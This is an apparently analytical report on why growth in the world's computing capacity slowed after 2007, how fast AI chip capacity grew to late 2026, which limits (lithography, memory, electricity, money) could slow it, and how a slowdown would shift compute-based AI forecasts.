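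AI Impacts also quotes a press release that puts annual growth in hardware revenue at 5.4 percent from 2005 to 2009. This is hard to reconcile with Gartner's figures, because spending would have had to grow by about 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2007 for growth to average 5.4 percent despite the fall in 2009.

A fall of 13 to 21 percent would be extreme, even by comparison with the recession year of 2009. That autumn, Gartner forecast a 16.5 percent decline in hardware spending for the year, in a forecast published by PresseBox, although its later figure for 2009 implies a decline of about 12 percent. For purchases of capacity to stop growing, spending would have had to fall at least that fast every year from 2007 to 2015. In July 2020, during the pandemic, Gartner (2020) forecast a fall of only 7.3 percent in total IT spending.

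Exchange rates explain much of the decline in 2015. In April of that year, Gartner expected total IT spending to fall by 1.3 percent in dollars but to rise by 3.1 percent at constant exchange rates. The dollar figure is still the right one to use for estimating capacity, because price-performance is also measured in dollars. If the euro loses value and hardware prices in Europe rise to match, the same budget in euros buys less computing.

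### PCs, phones and longer replacement cycles

PC sales peaked in the early 2010s. According to Gartner figures quoted in Mission Critical Magazine, PCs accounted for two-thirds of hardware spending in 2010, or about $243 billion. Gartner's forecast for 2015 was $226 billion, even with ultramobiles included. Over the same period people bought more phones, and Gartner expected total shipments of PCs, tablets and phones to rise by 2.8 percent in 2015, to 2.5 billion. A year later it thought the smartphone market was approaching saturation as well.

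The shift from PCs to phones could slow the growth of capacity even with constant spending, because much of a phone's price pays for its screen, radio, camera and battery. Suppose a dollar spent on phones buys half as much speed as a dollar spent on PCs. If phones rise from a third to two-thirds of spending over eight years, the average dollar buys 20 percent less speed than it would have without the shift. This takes almost 3 percent a year off growth.

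Buyers also kept their machines longer. Gartner, quoted in Datamation, attributed weaker growth in server and storage spending to longer replacement cycles and a faster move to the cloud. APMdigest reported in 2015 that companies were expected to delay replacing equipment because the strong dollar had made it more expensive.

A longer replacement cycle reduces spending much more than capacity. Suppose a company has 100 computers and replaces a quarter of them each year, and new models are 20 percent faster each year at the same price. If it starts keeping them for five years instead of four, it buys 20 a year instead of 25, so its spending falls by 20 percent. Its total capacity ends up about 8 percent lower than it would have been, because it still has 100 computers and they are slightly older on average. After that, capacity grows by 20 percent a year again.

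### How falling returns would reduce spending

A company buys computers for its most valuable tasks first. Each additional machine does a less valuable task, and the company stops buying when the next machine is worth less than it costs. A price cut makes more tasks worthwhile. How much more capacity buyers then purchase depends on how many tasks are worth slightly less than the old price.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. If it is constant, then:

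capacity bought = constant × price^(−elasticity)

spending = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

The table shows what happens when computing becomes 20 percent cheaper, which is the same as a 25 percent rise in speed per dollar.

| Price elasticity | Capacity bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | no change |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

When computing gets cheaper, spending on it falls if the price elasticity of demand is below 1, but the capacity bought keeps growing unless the elasticity is zero. Falling returns alone could explain near-zero growth only if buyers had almost no use for more computing at any lower price.

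Slower price declines can also reduce spending growth when returns have not changed, so weak spending does not prove that returns have fallen. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending grows by 22 percent a year if speed per dollar rises by 50 percent a year, but by only 10 percent if it rises by 20 percent.

### What happened to the elasticity

In the twentieth century, spending rose as computing became cheaper. *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (DeLong 2003) found that US spending on information technology (IT) rose from about 1 percent of GDP in 1960 to 5 to 6 percent in 2000. DeLong expected demand to stay highly elastic, so further price declines would keep raising the share of income people spent on IT.

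If price was the only reason for the rise, the elasticity follows from two growth rates:

elasticity = 1 + ln(1 + growth in share of GDP) / ln(1 + growth in speed per dollar)

DeLong puts growth in the share at 5 percent a year, and Nordhaus found that speed per dollar rose by about 50 percent a year. These give an elasticity of about 1.1. (The official price index that DeLong used fell by only 5 to 10 percent a year, which would imply an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.)

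The same calculation for 2007–15 gives about 0.9. Hardware spending grew by about 1 percent a year and gross world product by about 2.4 percent, so hardware's share of output shrank by 1.4 percent a year. Speed per dollar rose by 15 to 26 percent a year over the same period. The comparison with DeLong's figures is rough, because his are for the United States and include software and communications equipment.

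The decline in elasticity from 1.1 to 0.9 is consistent with falling returns, but its effect is small. If speed per dollar rises by 20 percent a year, purchases of capacity grow by 22 percent a year with an elasticity of 1.1 and by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.9.

### Were people getting less from extra computing?

The economist Robert Gordon was already arguing in 2000 that returns were falling. According to a CFA Institute summary, he found that demand had become less responsive to price, and thought that the biggest benefits of computers had probably come a decade earlier. The main limit was human time. NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective* reports Gordon's remark that he couldn't think or type any faster than on a 1983 PC, which was a sixtieth as fast as his current one.

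In a later paper, Gordon argued that growth in demand in the late 1990s had been unsustainable even though computing power was still growing exponentially. Some causes of the boom were temporary, such as the telecom bubble, and others could not be repeated, such as the invention of the web. Software innovation had also fallen far behind hardware.

If returns were already so low by 2000, it is hard to see why general-purpose capacity then grew by 56 percent a year until 2007, as Hilbert and López found. Naik's suggestion that computers had become "good enough" for most people fits the later fall in PC spending better. But buying phones may also have left people with less money for PCs.

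Slow productivity growth, often taken as a sign of low returns, can also result from low investment. If companies buy fewer computers, productivity grows more slowly even if each computer is as useful as before. *ICT Services and their Prices* (Byrne and Corrado, 2017) estimates that US output per hour grew by only about 0.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, the slowest five-year rate since the Second World War, and attributes part of the slowdown to weak investment in IT. The slowdown alone therefore doesn't show that returns fell first.

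Coyle and Hampton argue that computing power does not limit productivity. Computing kept getting cheaper, but only a minority of firms seem able to use digital technology to become more productive, because doing so also requires training people and reorganising work. If they are right, extra computers would be worth little to most firms, but could become more valuable after those firms reorganise.

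The growth of cloud computing is evidence against a general fall in returns. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) reports that revenue at Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing over the internet, grew by 70 percent in 2015 and 55 percent in 2016. Investment by the largest US cloud companies rose by 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2015 and reached roughly $50 billion a year. Some of the demand came from companies that would otherwise have bought their own servers, so the growth of cloud computing overstates the growth of computing as a whole.

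Byrne and colleagues found that the price of renting a virtual machine from Amazon, adjusted for quality, fell by about 7 percent a year from 2009 to 2016. If hardware costs fell by 13 to 21 percent a year, cloud customers received only part of the savings. Their use of computing may have grown more slowly as a result, even if they valued extra computing as much as ever.

The AI boom is stronger evidence that people will still pay for more computing. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on one type of Nvidia chip, almost a fifth of what the world spent on all data centre systems in 2015. This is consistent with Gordon's point about the web, that demand depends on new uses. Returns can fall for years while people use computers in familiar ways, then rise again when someone finds a valuable new use.

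### Getting more from the same machines

Companies may also have needed less new hardware because they made better use of what they had. They traditionally ran one program on each server, which left most of its capacity idle. Virtual machines let several programs share a server, and cloud companies use them to share servers among many customers. According to Byrne and Corrado, the number of virtual machines per US server rose by 12 percent a year from 2007 to 2013, roughly doubling.

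Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assumed that active servers in companies' own data centres used 10 percent of their capacity on average until 2010. They assumed 45 percent for hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies run. On these figures, two hyperscale servers can replace nine of a company's own:

9 × 10% = 2 × 45%

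Installed capacity falls by 78 percent if the servers are equally fast, but the amount of computing done stays the same.

Growth in US server shipments slowed, which fits this explanation. Shehabi and colleagues found that shipments grew by 15 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 5 percent from 2005 to 2010 and 3 percent after that. Nearly all the growth after 2010 came from servers for hyperscale data centres. Virtualisation was only one cause, since the recession also reduced shipments in 2009.

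Server sales fell much more sharply. Byrne and colleagues cite data from the research firm IDC showing that the value of sales to US firms fell by 11 percent a year from 2004 to 2016. This is the only spending series here that fell almost fast enough to cancel the gains in price-performance. Byrne and colleagues suggest that higher utilisation explains part of the decline.

But official investment figures, and perhaps the sales data too, miss some of the equipment that cloud companies assemble themselves. Byrne and colleagues estimate that US statistics left out about $58 billion of such equipment in 2015. Including this kind of equipment would raise annual growth in IT equipment spending by about 2 percentage points in 2007–15. The estimate is rough because they assume that the finished equipment was worth no more than its parts, which makes it too low, and that IT service firms used all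 the electronics they bought to build equipment for themselves, which could make it too high.

Higher utilisation can greatly increase effective capacity. Suppose that every server ran at 10 percent of capacity in 2007, and that by 2015 hyperscale data centres held 40 percent of servers and ran them at 45 percent, while the rest stayed at 10 percent. If servers everywhere were equally fast, average utilisation would have risen to 24 percent, an increase of about 12 percent a year. Installed capacity that grew by 20 percent a year would then have provided 34 percent more useful computing each year.

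A company can make the 4.5-fold gain from raising server utilisation from 10 to 45 percent only once. Servers also held only about 3 percent of installed general-purpose capacity in 2007, so using them better cannot explain much of a slowdown in total capacity growth unless work also moved to them from PCs. Shehabi and colleagues assumed these utilisation rates rather than measuring them across all US servers.

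More efficient use of hardware may eventually lead companies to buy more of it. Byrne and Corrado point out that cloud computing reduces the hardware needed for a given amount of work, but also makes computing cheaper for users. If companies need half as many servers per task and respond by running three times as many tasks, they need 50 percent more servers.

### Which explanation fits the record?

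Each explanation would have left different traces:

| | Speed per dollar | Hardware spending | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower price declines | grows more slowly | grows more slowly if elasticity is above 1 | little change |
| Falling returns | keeps its old pace | grows more slowly or falls | steady or lower |
| Better use of machines | keeps its old pace | grows more slowly or falls at first | rises |
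| **Record for 2007–15** | grew more slowly | almost flat | probably rose in data centres, unclear elsewhere |

Only slower price declines fit the first column, and they account for most of the slowdown. The share due to weaker spending depends on how fast spending grew before 2007. General-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year from 1986 to 2007, and purchases of capacity grew by 16 to 27 percent a year afterwards. If spending had been growing by 5 percent a year before 2007, the drop to 1 percent explains 12 to 17 percent of the slowdown, measured in logarithms.

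If spending had been growing by 12 percent a year, the share would rise to between 32 and 44 percent. US IT spending grew at roughly that 12 percent rate before 2000, since its share of GDP rose by 5 percent a year and GDP in current dollars rose by about 7 percent. World spending on hardware alone probably grew more slowly.

Falling returns and better use have similar effects on spending, so spending figures cannot distinguish them. In data centres, better use is the more convincing explanation, because customers were buying far more cloud computing while the number of servers grew slowly. For PCs, falling returns are more convincing, because people spent less on them even though the machines were still improving, and there is no evidence that owners used them more fully. But some of the work that once needed a faster PC had moved to phones and data centres, so lower PC spending does not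 mean people wanted less computing overall.

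## How fast is capacity growing now, and what could slow it?

The computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025 and grew about 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Growth will probably slow further, because the chips already need about as much electricity as New York State, and buyers are spending close to a trillion dollars a year on chips and data centers. But the published forecasts still imply growth of 50 percent a year or more around 2030. Growth would stop within a year or two only if chip sales collapsed.

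These figures leave out phones, PCs and ordinary servers, whose capacity is probably growing much more slowly.

### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type these companies have sold, mainly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and converts the counts to H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. For most chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon.

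Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raised the estimate for the end of 2025 to about 20 million. Much of the difference probably comes from the last quarter of the year, because Epoch AI at first had Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October.

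Not all of these chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if it takes six. A constant delay lowers the capacity in use but not its growth rate. For example, when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay keeps the capacity in use about 20 percent below the total sold.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its capacity estimates. This hardly matters yet, because the chips sold in 2022 total only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents.

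### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI capacity, and they measure different things:

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity of Nvidia's chips | 2019–24 | 2.3× |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2022–25 | 3.3× |
| The same | 2023 | about 6× |
| The same | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total capacity of all AI chips sold so far | 2025 | about 3× |
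| Total 8-bit capacity | year to late 2026 | 2.6× |

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total capacity, but fitted it to quarterly sales. The 90 percent confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1. The trend starts in 2022, so it includes the jump in sales that followed the release of ChatGPT. Sales recorded in the database rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. A trend that starts in 2024 is lower mainly because it leaves out that jump.

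Growth in sales can differ from growth in the stock for years. In 2023, when sales rose almost sixfold, Nvidia's installed capacity grew by only about 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's older study of the company. Owners already had many older chips, and the new ones took time to install. (The older study also assumes more sales in 2022 than the newer database does, which makes growth in 2023 look slower.)

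In 2025 the stock grew faster than sales. Buyers bought 2.7 times as much capacity as in 2024, but the stock tripled, because it had been small compared with the new purchases. This means that growth in the stock will now fall towards 2.5-fold a year even if sales keep their present pace. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13.3 million that year, and the next year looks like this:

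purchases in 2026: 13.3 × 2.5 ≈ 33 million

stock at the end of 2026: 20 + 33 = 53 million, or 2.7 times the year before

That is close to the 2.6-fold growth reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 18 November 2026, the newest figure for total capacity. In the same update, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so growth in peak 8-bit speed understates how much more of this work the chips can do.

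Epoch AI saw signs in October that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is almost four times what Nvidia and Google together sold in the last quarter of 2023.

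Spending and price-performance account for the current pace. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023:

1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53

### How the number format changes the comparison with 2015

It is tempting to set these totals against AI Impacts' estimate of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all the world's hardware at the end of 2015. The result depends on the number format. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Nvidia's specification for the same chip lists 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For 15 million H100s:

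8-bit: 1.5 × 10^7 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^22

32-bit: 1.5 × 10^7 × 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1 × 10^21

| Number format | Capacity of 15 million H100s (operations per second) | Implied annual growth, 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3.0 × 10^22 | 35 to 65% |
| 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^22 | 26 to 54% |
| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10^21 | −4 to 18% |

With 20 million H100-equivalents, estimated growth in capacity is 39 to 70 percent measured in 8-bit operations and −1 to 21 percent measured in 32-bit operations. The choice of precision can therefore change the estimate for the same chips from fast growth to none.

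Neither range is a good estimate of how fast the world's capacity grew, because the 2025 figure covers only AI chips, while the 2015 figure covers all hardware and comes from a price that fits 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit total is also probably too high, because the 15 million includes newer chips that aren't H100s. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 H100s because of its 8-bit speed, but its 32-bit speed is not nearly as much higher than the H100's.

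An AI company that can switch from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on an H100 gets 30 times the speed. This one-off gain is equivalent to growth of 40 percent a year for a decade. The recent growth rates for AI chips do not include such gains, because they compare speeds in the same number format.

### A forecast of slower growth

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth will keep slowing, from 3.4-fold a year in the past and about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. AI capacity would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

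These rates appear to measure electrical power, not operations per second, because the totals are in gigawatts and the evidence for the slowdown so far is Epoch AI's chart of the power that AI chips need. Measuring power instead of operations more than doubles China's share of the world's AI capacity, from about 5 percent in H100-equivalents to about 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because its chips use more energy per operation.

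The estimate of 30 GW comes from Epoch AI, which added up the rated power of all the chips and multiplied by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The chips themselves therefore needed about 12 GW at the end of 2025. A year earlier, the chips in Epoch AI's database needed about 5.4 GW. Power grew about 2.2-fold in 2025, while computing capacity tripled:

3 / 2.2 ≈ 1.36

The average chip thus performed about 36 percent more operations per watt than a year before. Other comparisons give similar rates. A B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and draws 1.7 times as much power, so operations per watt rose about 21 percent a year over the two years between them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies that operations per watt rose about 43 percent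 a year.

If operations per watt keep improving by 20 to 40 percent a year, power growth of 1.25-fold means that operations grow by:

1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5

1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75

In the slowest year of this forecast, computing capacity still grows by 50 to 75 percent, which is close to the long-run rate that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers.

Part of the slowdown from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold comes from a gap in the data. Epoch AI's series leaves out chips sold before 2022, so its early totals are too low and its early growth rates too high. The chips sold in 2022 needed only about 0.35 GW. If older chips needed another 0.5 GW, counting them would cut power growth from 4.1-fold to 2.3-fold in 2023 and from 3.8-fold to 3-fold in 2024. Growth did fall in 2025, but one slower year is weaker evidence of a slowdown than a steady decline since 2022 would be.

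The figure of 1.25 for 2031 has even less behind it. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast shows that it started from an estimate of 300 GW in 2030 by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Europe 2031 then fitted a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off at a ceiling, and read off 373 GW for 2031. The growth rate is simply the ratio of the two:

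373 / 300 = 1.24

Extending the forecast with a logistic curve would bring growth near zero within a decade, because a logistic curve always levels off, whatever the cause of the slowdown. A curve that passes through 30 GW at the end of 2025, 300 GW in 2030 and 373 GW in 2031 would grow 15 percent in 2032 and 9 percent in 2033, and would level off at about 520 GW.

The AI Futures Project had not published the 300 GW estimate when Europe 2031 used it. The project's earlier *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) modelled chip production from supply-chain bottlenecks. Europe 2031 cites that forecast's figure of 435 GW for 2030, so the newer estimate is about 30 percent lower.

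The industry can build more each year even as the growth rate falls. On Europe 2031's path, the world adds about 73 GW in 2031, compared with about 16 GW in 2025.

### Chip-making machines, memory and packaging

Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW, or 390 to 430 GW if half their output went to AI chips.

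Europe 2031 predicts growth from 30 GW to 373 GW, which would take 343 GW of new chips, or 39 to 44 percent of what the lithography machines could make. By this calculation, lithography would allow faster growth than predicted, provided that chip factories could take capacity away from phones and PCs.

High prices encourage ASML to expand and chip factories to use their machines more intensively. But the estimate of 700 machines already counts many that ASML has yet to deliver, so ASML's expansion would raise the limit only if it went beyond what is already planned. That would take time, because ASML's specialised suppliers would have to expand too, and a chip factory has to be ready to receive each machine.

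A finished AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and packaging that joins the memory to the processor. The scarcest input limits how many chips can be finished. If factories can make 50 percent more processors but get only 20 percent more memory, they can finish only 20 percent more chips of the same design. Europe 2031 names memory and packaging as further bottlenecks but does not estimate how much either will limit production.

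The sharp rise in memory prices in 2026 suggests that memory is already scarce, and it gives memory makers a strong reason to build factories. Until those factories open, memory makers can increase supplies for AI mainly by making less memory for phones and PCs. That would keep AI capacity growing but slow the growth of the world's other computing capacity.

Supply, rather than demand, currently limits growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. According to Europe 2031, the supply chain is producing close to as many AI chips as it can, so a new data centre in Europe would mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

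### Electricity and construction

Running every AI chip at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity supply to grow much more slowly than chip production has. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple over those five years, growing about 25 percent a year.

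This is hard to reconcile with Europe 2031's path. If 300 GW of AI data centres ran at full power all year in 2030, they would use:

300 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 2,600 terawatt-hours

That is almost three times the IEA's projection for data centres of every kind. Two possible explanations are each too small to account for the gap. Data centres draw less than their rated power, and Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 may be a little high, since Epoch elsewhere puts the total at roughly twice the chips' own power.

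The IEA's path, a tripling in the five years to 2030, looks too low for the next few years. At the 2025 rate, the power that AI chips need would triple in about 17 months. The IEA's path therefore requires either a sharp slowdown almost immediately or many chips waiting for a grid connection. The IEA does say that bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely.

This table converts each limit from power to operations, assuming operations per watt improve by 20 to 40 percent a year. The rates for lithography and for Europe 2031's average cover the period from the start of 2026 to the end of 2031.

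| Path | Power, growth per year | Operations, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all output used for AI | 1.7–1.8× | 2.1–2.5× |
| Lithography, half of output used for AI | 1.6× | 1.9–2.2× |
| Europe 2031, average | 1.5× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Europe 2031, in 2031 | 1.25× | 1.5–1.75× |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres to 2030 | 1.25× | 1.5–1.75× |

All of these are slower than today's growth, and none is near zero.

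Construction time could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which is the time between starting a project and using it. Companies will also stop to reconsider more often when they have to commit far more money and wait longer to see whether it pays off. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI owns or rents about $15 billion worth of computing hardware and increases it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its hardware would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030. With longer lead times, OpenAI would reach that size about five years later, and its average growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year.

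Builders have so far kept lead times short. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's November dashboard. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size first, the capacity of the largest site will grow about 2.2-fold a year until then, compared with 3.3-fold recently. This is some evidence of the slowdown the lead-time argument predicts, although companies may have larger projects they have not announced.

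Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) examined the same kinds of limit and concluded that chips, energy and investment could probably all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy as the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown.

### Money

Spending on AI data centres and their equipment will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. If it kept growing by 70 percent a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2029 and $8.4 trillion in 2030, or roughly 5 and 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would have to grow even faster, more than doubling annually, to quadruple the world's AI capacity every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Unlike the limits on machines and electricity,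 the limit on spending does not depend on engineering estimates, because spending cannot outgrow the whole economy indefinitely. At 70 percent a year, it would have to slow to the economy's pace within a few years.

Buyers are also using up the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to increase spending further. These five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so decisions by a few boards of directors could slow the whole market.

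The largest cloud companies have turned to the bond market. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that the financing had become complex and circular, which makes it easier for trouble in one place to spread.

Share prices have fallen too. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that AI shares dropped again on 4 December. Lower share prices slow the growth of capacity only if companies respond by cutting their budgets or lenders demand higher interest. Even then, chips already on order would still arrive for some time.

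Campbell Hutcheson studied the financing of Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI in August and thought money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. That assessment came before the fall in share prices, so it is less reassuring now.

Forecasters who expected spending to level off have been wrong before. The research firm Omdia predicted that yearly sales of AI chips for data centres would grow from $78 billion to only $151 billion in 2029, with a turning point in 2026, UKTIN reported. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion, according to Epoch AI, a rate of about $240 billion a year. The two firms' definitions may differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

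S&P Global (2026) expects a gentler slowdown. It projects that revenue from infrastructure for training and running AI models will rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, an increase of 31 percent a year. If each dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more performance every year, the amount of capacity bought each year would grow 1.7- to 1.9-fold annually.

### What if spending stopped growing?

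Suppose that spending on AI chips stays at its 2026 level from now on. The stock starts at 53 million H100-equivalents, with 33 million bought in the latest year. Its growth then depends on how quickly chips improve for the money:

| Growth of the stock in | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, chips improve by 49% a year | 93% | 72% | 62% | 57% |
| Flat spending, chips improve by 30% a year | 81% | 58% | 48% | 42% |
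| Flat spending, chips do not improve | 63% | 38% | 28% | 22% |
| Spending halves in 2027, chips improve by 30% a year | 41% | 38% | 35% | 34% |

The table does not subtract retired chips, but doing so would make little difference before 2030. If chips last five years and do not improve, growth reaches zero in 2031, because that year's purchases only replace the chips bought in 2026.

The stock would stop growing as early as 2027 only if purchases that year fell by 99 percent, from 33 million H100-equivalents to about 0.3 million. That is how many were sold in 2022, and if chips last five years, those are the ones that will wear out in 2027. Halving the budget would still leave growth above 30 percent.

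### Delayed training runs

A company can also slow down by choice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay leaves the world's installed capacity unchanged, and Anthropic can use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers. If some chips stood idle, effective capacity would fall for a few weeks and then recover.

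The stock keeps growing during such a delay. At 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI capacity grows about 12 percent in six weeks, so a company that keeps its share has more computing power for the postponed run than it would have had on the original date. A delay would slow the growth of the stock only if it were long or widespread enough that companies cancelled chip orders.

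## What would a slowdown to near zero do to compute forecasts?

If growth in computing capacity fell to near zero, forecasts for the next year or two would change little, but forecasts of anything that needs a thousand times today's capacity would shift decades later. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more computing power, and forecasters disagree on this.

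### How long a thousandfold increase takes

At a constant growth rate, the waiting time is:

years = ln(1,000) / ln(1 + annual growth)

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | AI chip sales, 2022–25 | 6 |
| 2.6-fold | total AI capacity, year to late 2026 | 7 |
| 86% | application-specific computers, 1986–2007 | 11 |
| 58% | general-purpose computers per person, 1986–2007 | 15 |
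| 25% | top of AI Impacts' range for 2007–15 | 31 |
| 5% | growth near zero | 142 |

An error of a given size in the growth rate changes the wait far more when growth is slow. A fall from 86 to 58 percent a year adds four years, while a fall from 25 to 5 percent adds 111. AI Impacts' range of 0 to 25 percent implies a wait of at least 31 years, with no upper limit because the wait never ends at zero growth.

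Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows 4- to 5-fold a year. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in four to five years.

### Linear growth and a plateau

The stock of chips can still grow a lot after it stops growing exponentially. Suppose people keep buying 33 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the number for 2026, and never scrap any. The stock then grows linearly from 53 million, by 33 million a year. If each chip instead lasts five years, the stock levels off at 165 million in 2031.

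| | Years until the stock doubles | Years to tenfold | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold growth continues | 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Constant purchases, no scrapping | 1.6 | 14 | 1,600 |
| Constant purchases, chips last five years | 1.6 | never | never |

Percentage growth is a poor guide to which of these is happening. If people bought the same amount of computing capacity every year for 20 years and scrapped none, the stock would be 13 times its present size but growing by less than 5 percent a year. Someone who saw only that rate might conclude that people had almost stopped buying chips.

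AI development would also continue if computing capacity plateaued. Epoch AI points out that companies can train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. They can also train each model for longer on the same chips. A year-long training run uses four times as many operations as a three-month run, though few companies would want to wait that long for each model.

### How forecasts use compute

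The usual method is to estimate how much compute a given capability requires, then project when a developer will have that much. Most models count better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* combines an estimate of the compute required with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of hardware. A slowdown in investment and hardware would delay the date when projected compute reaches the required amount.

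AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews the method's long history. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in operations per second, and in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain. Cotra allowed for better algorithms as well as more hardware, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

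Later models added feedback from AI to research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with the settings he chose. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the inputs alone moves the model's median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. There is no reason to expect the model to be less sensitive to a slowdown.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats hardware growth as a result of people's decisions. Investment in research makes chips and algorithms more efficient, which makes further investment worthwhile, but expanding production quickly costs extra. With median settings, it predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. In a model like this, a hardware slowdown also reduces the automation that would have paid for more hardware, which slows hardware growth further.

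The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model estimates the compute requirement from trends in AI performance instead of from the brain. When the project lowered its projections of the leading company's compute and staff, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved back by about one year. Counting the compute needed for experiments, which the project's older model ignored, added about another year. The delay is modest partly because most progress in the simulations comes from software, and partly because the project assumed slower growth rather than none.

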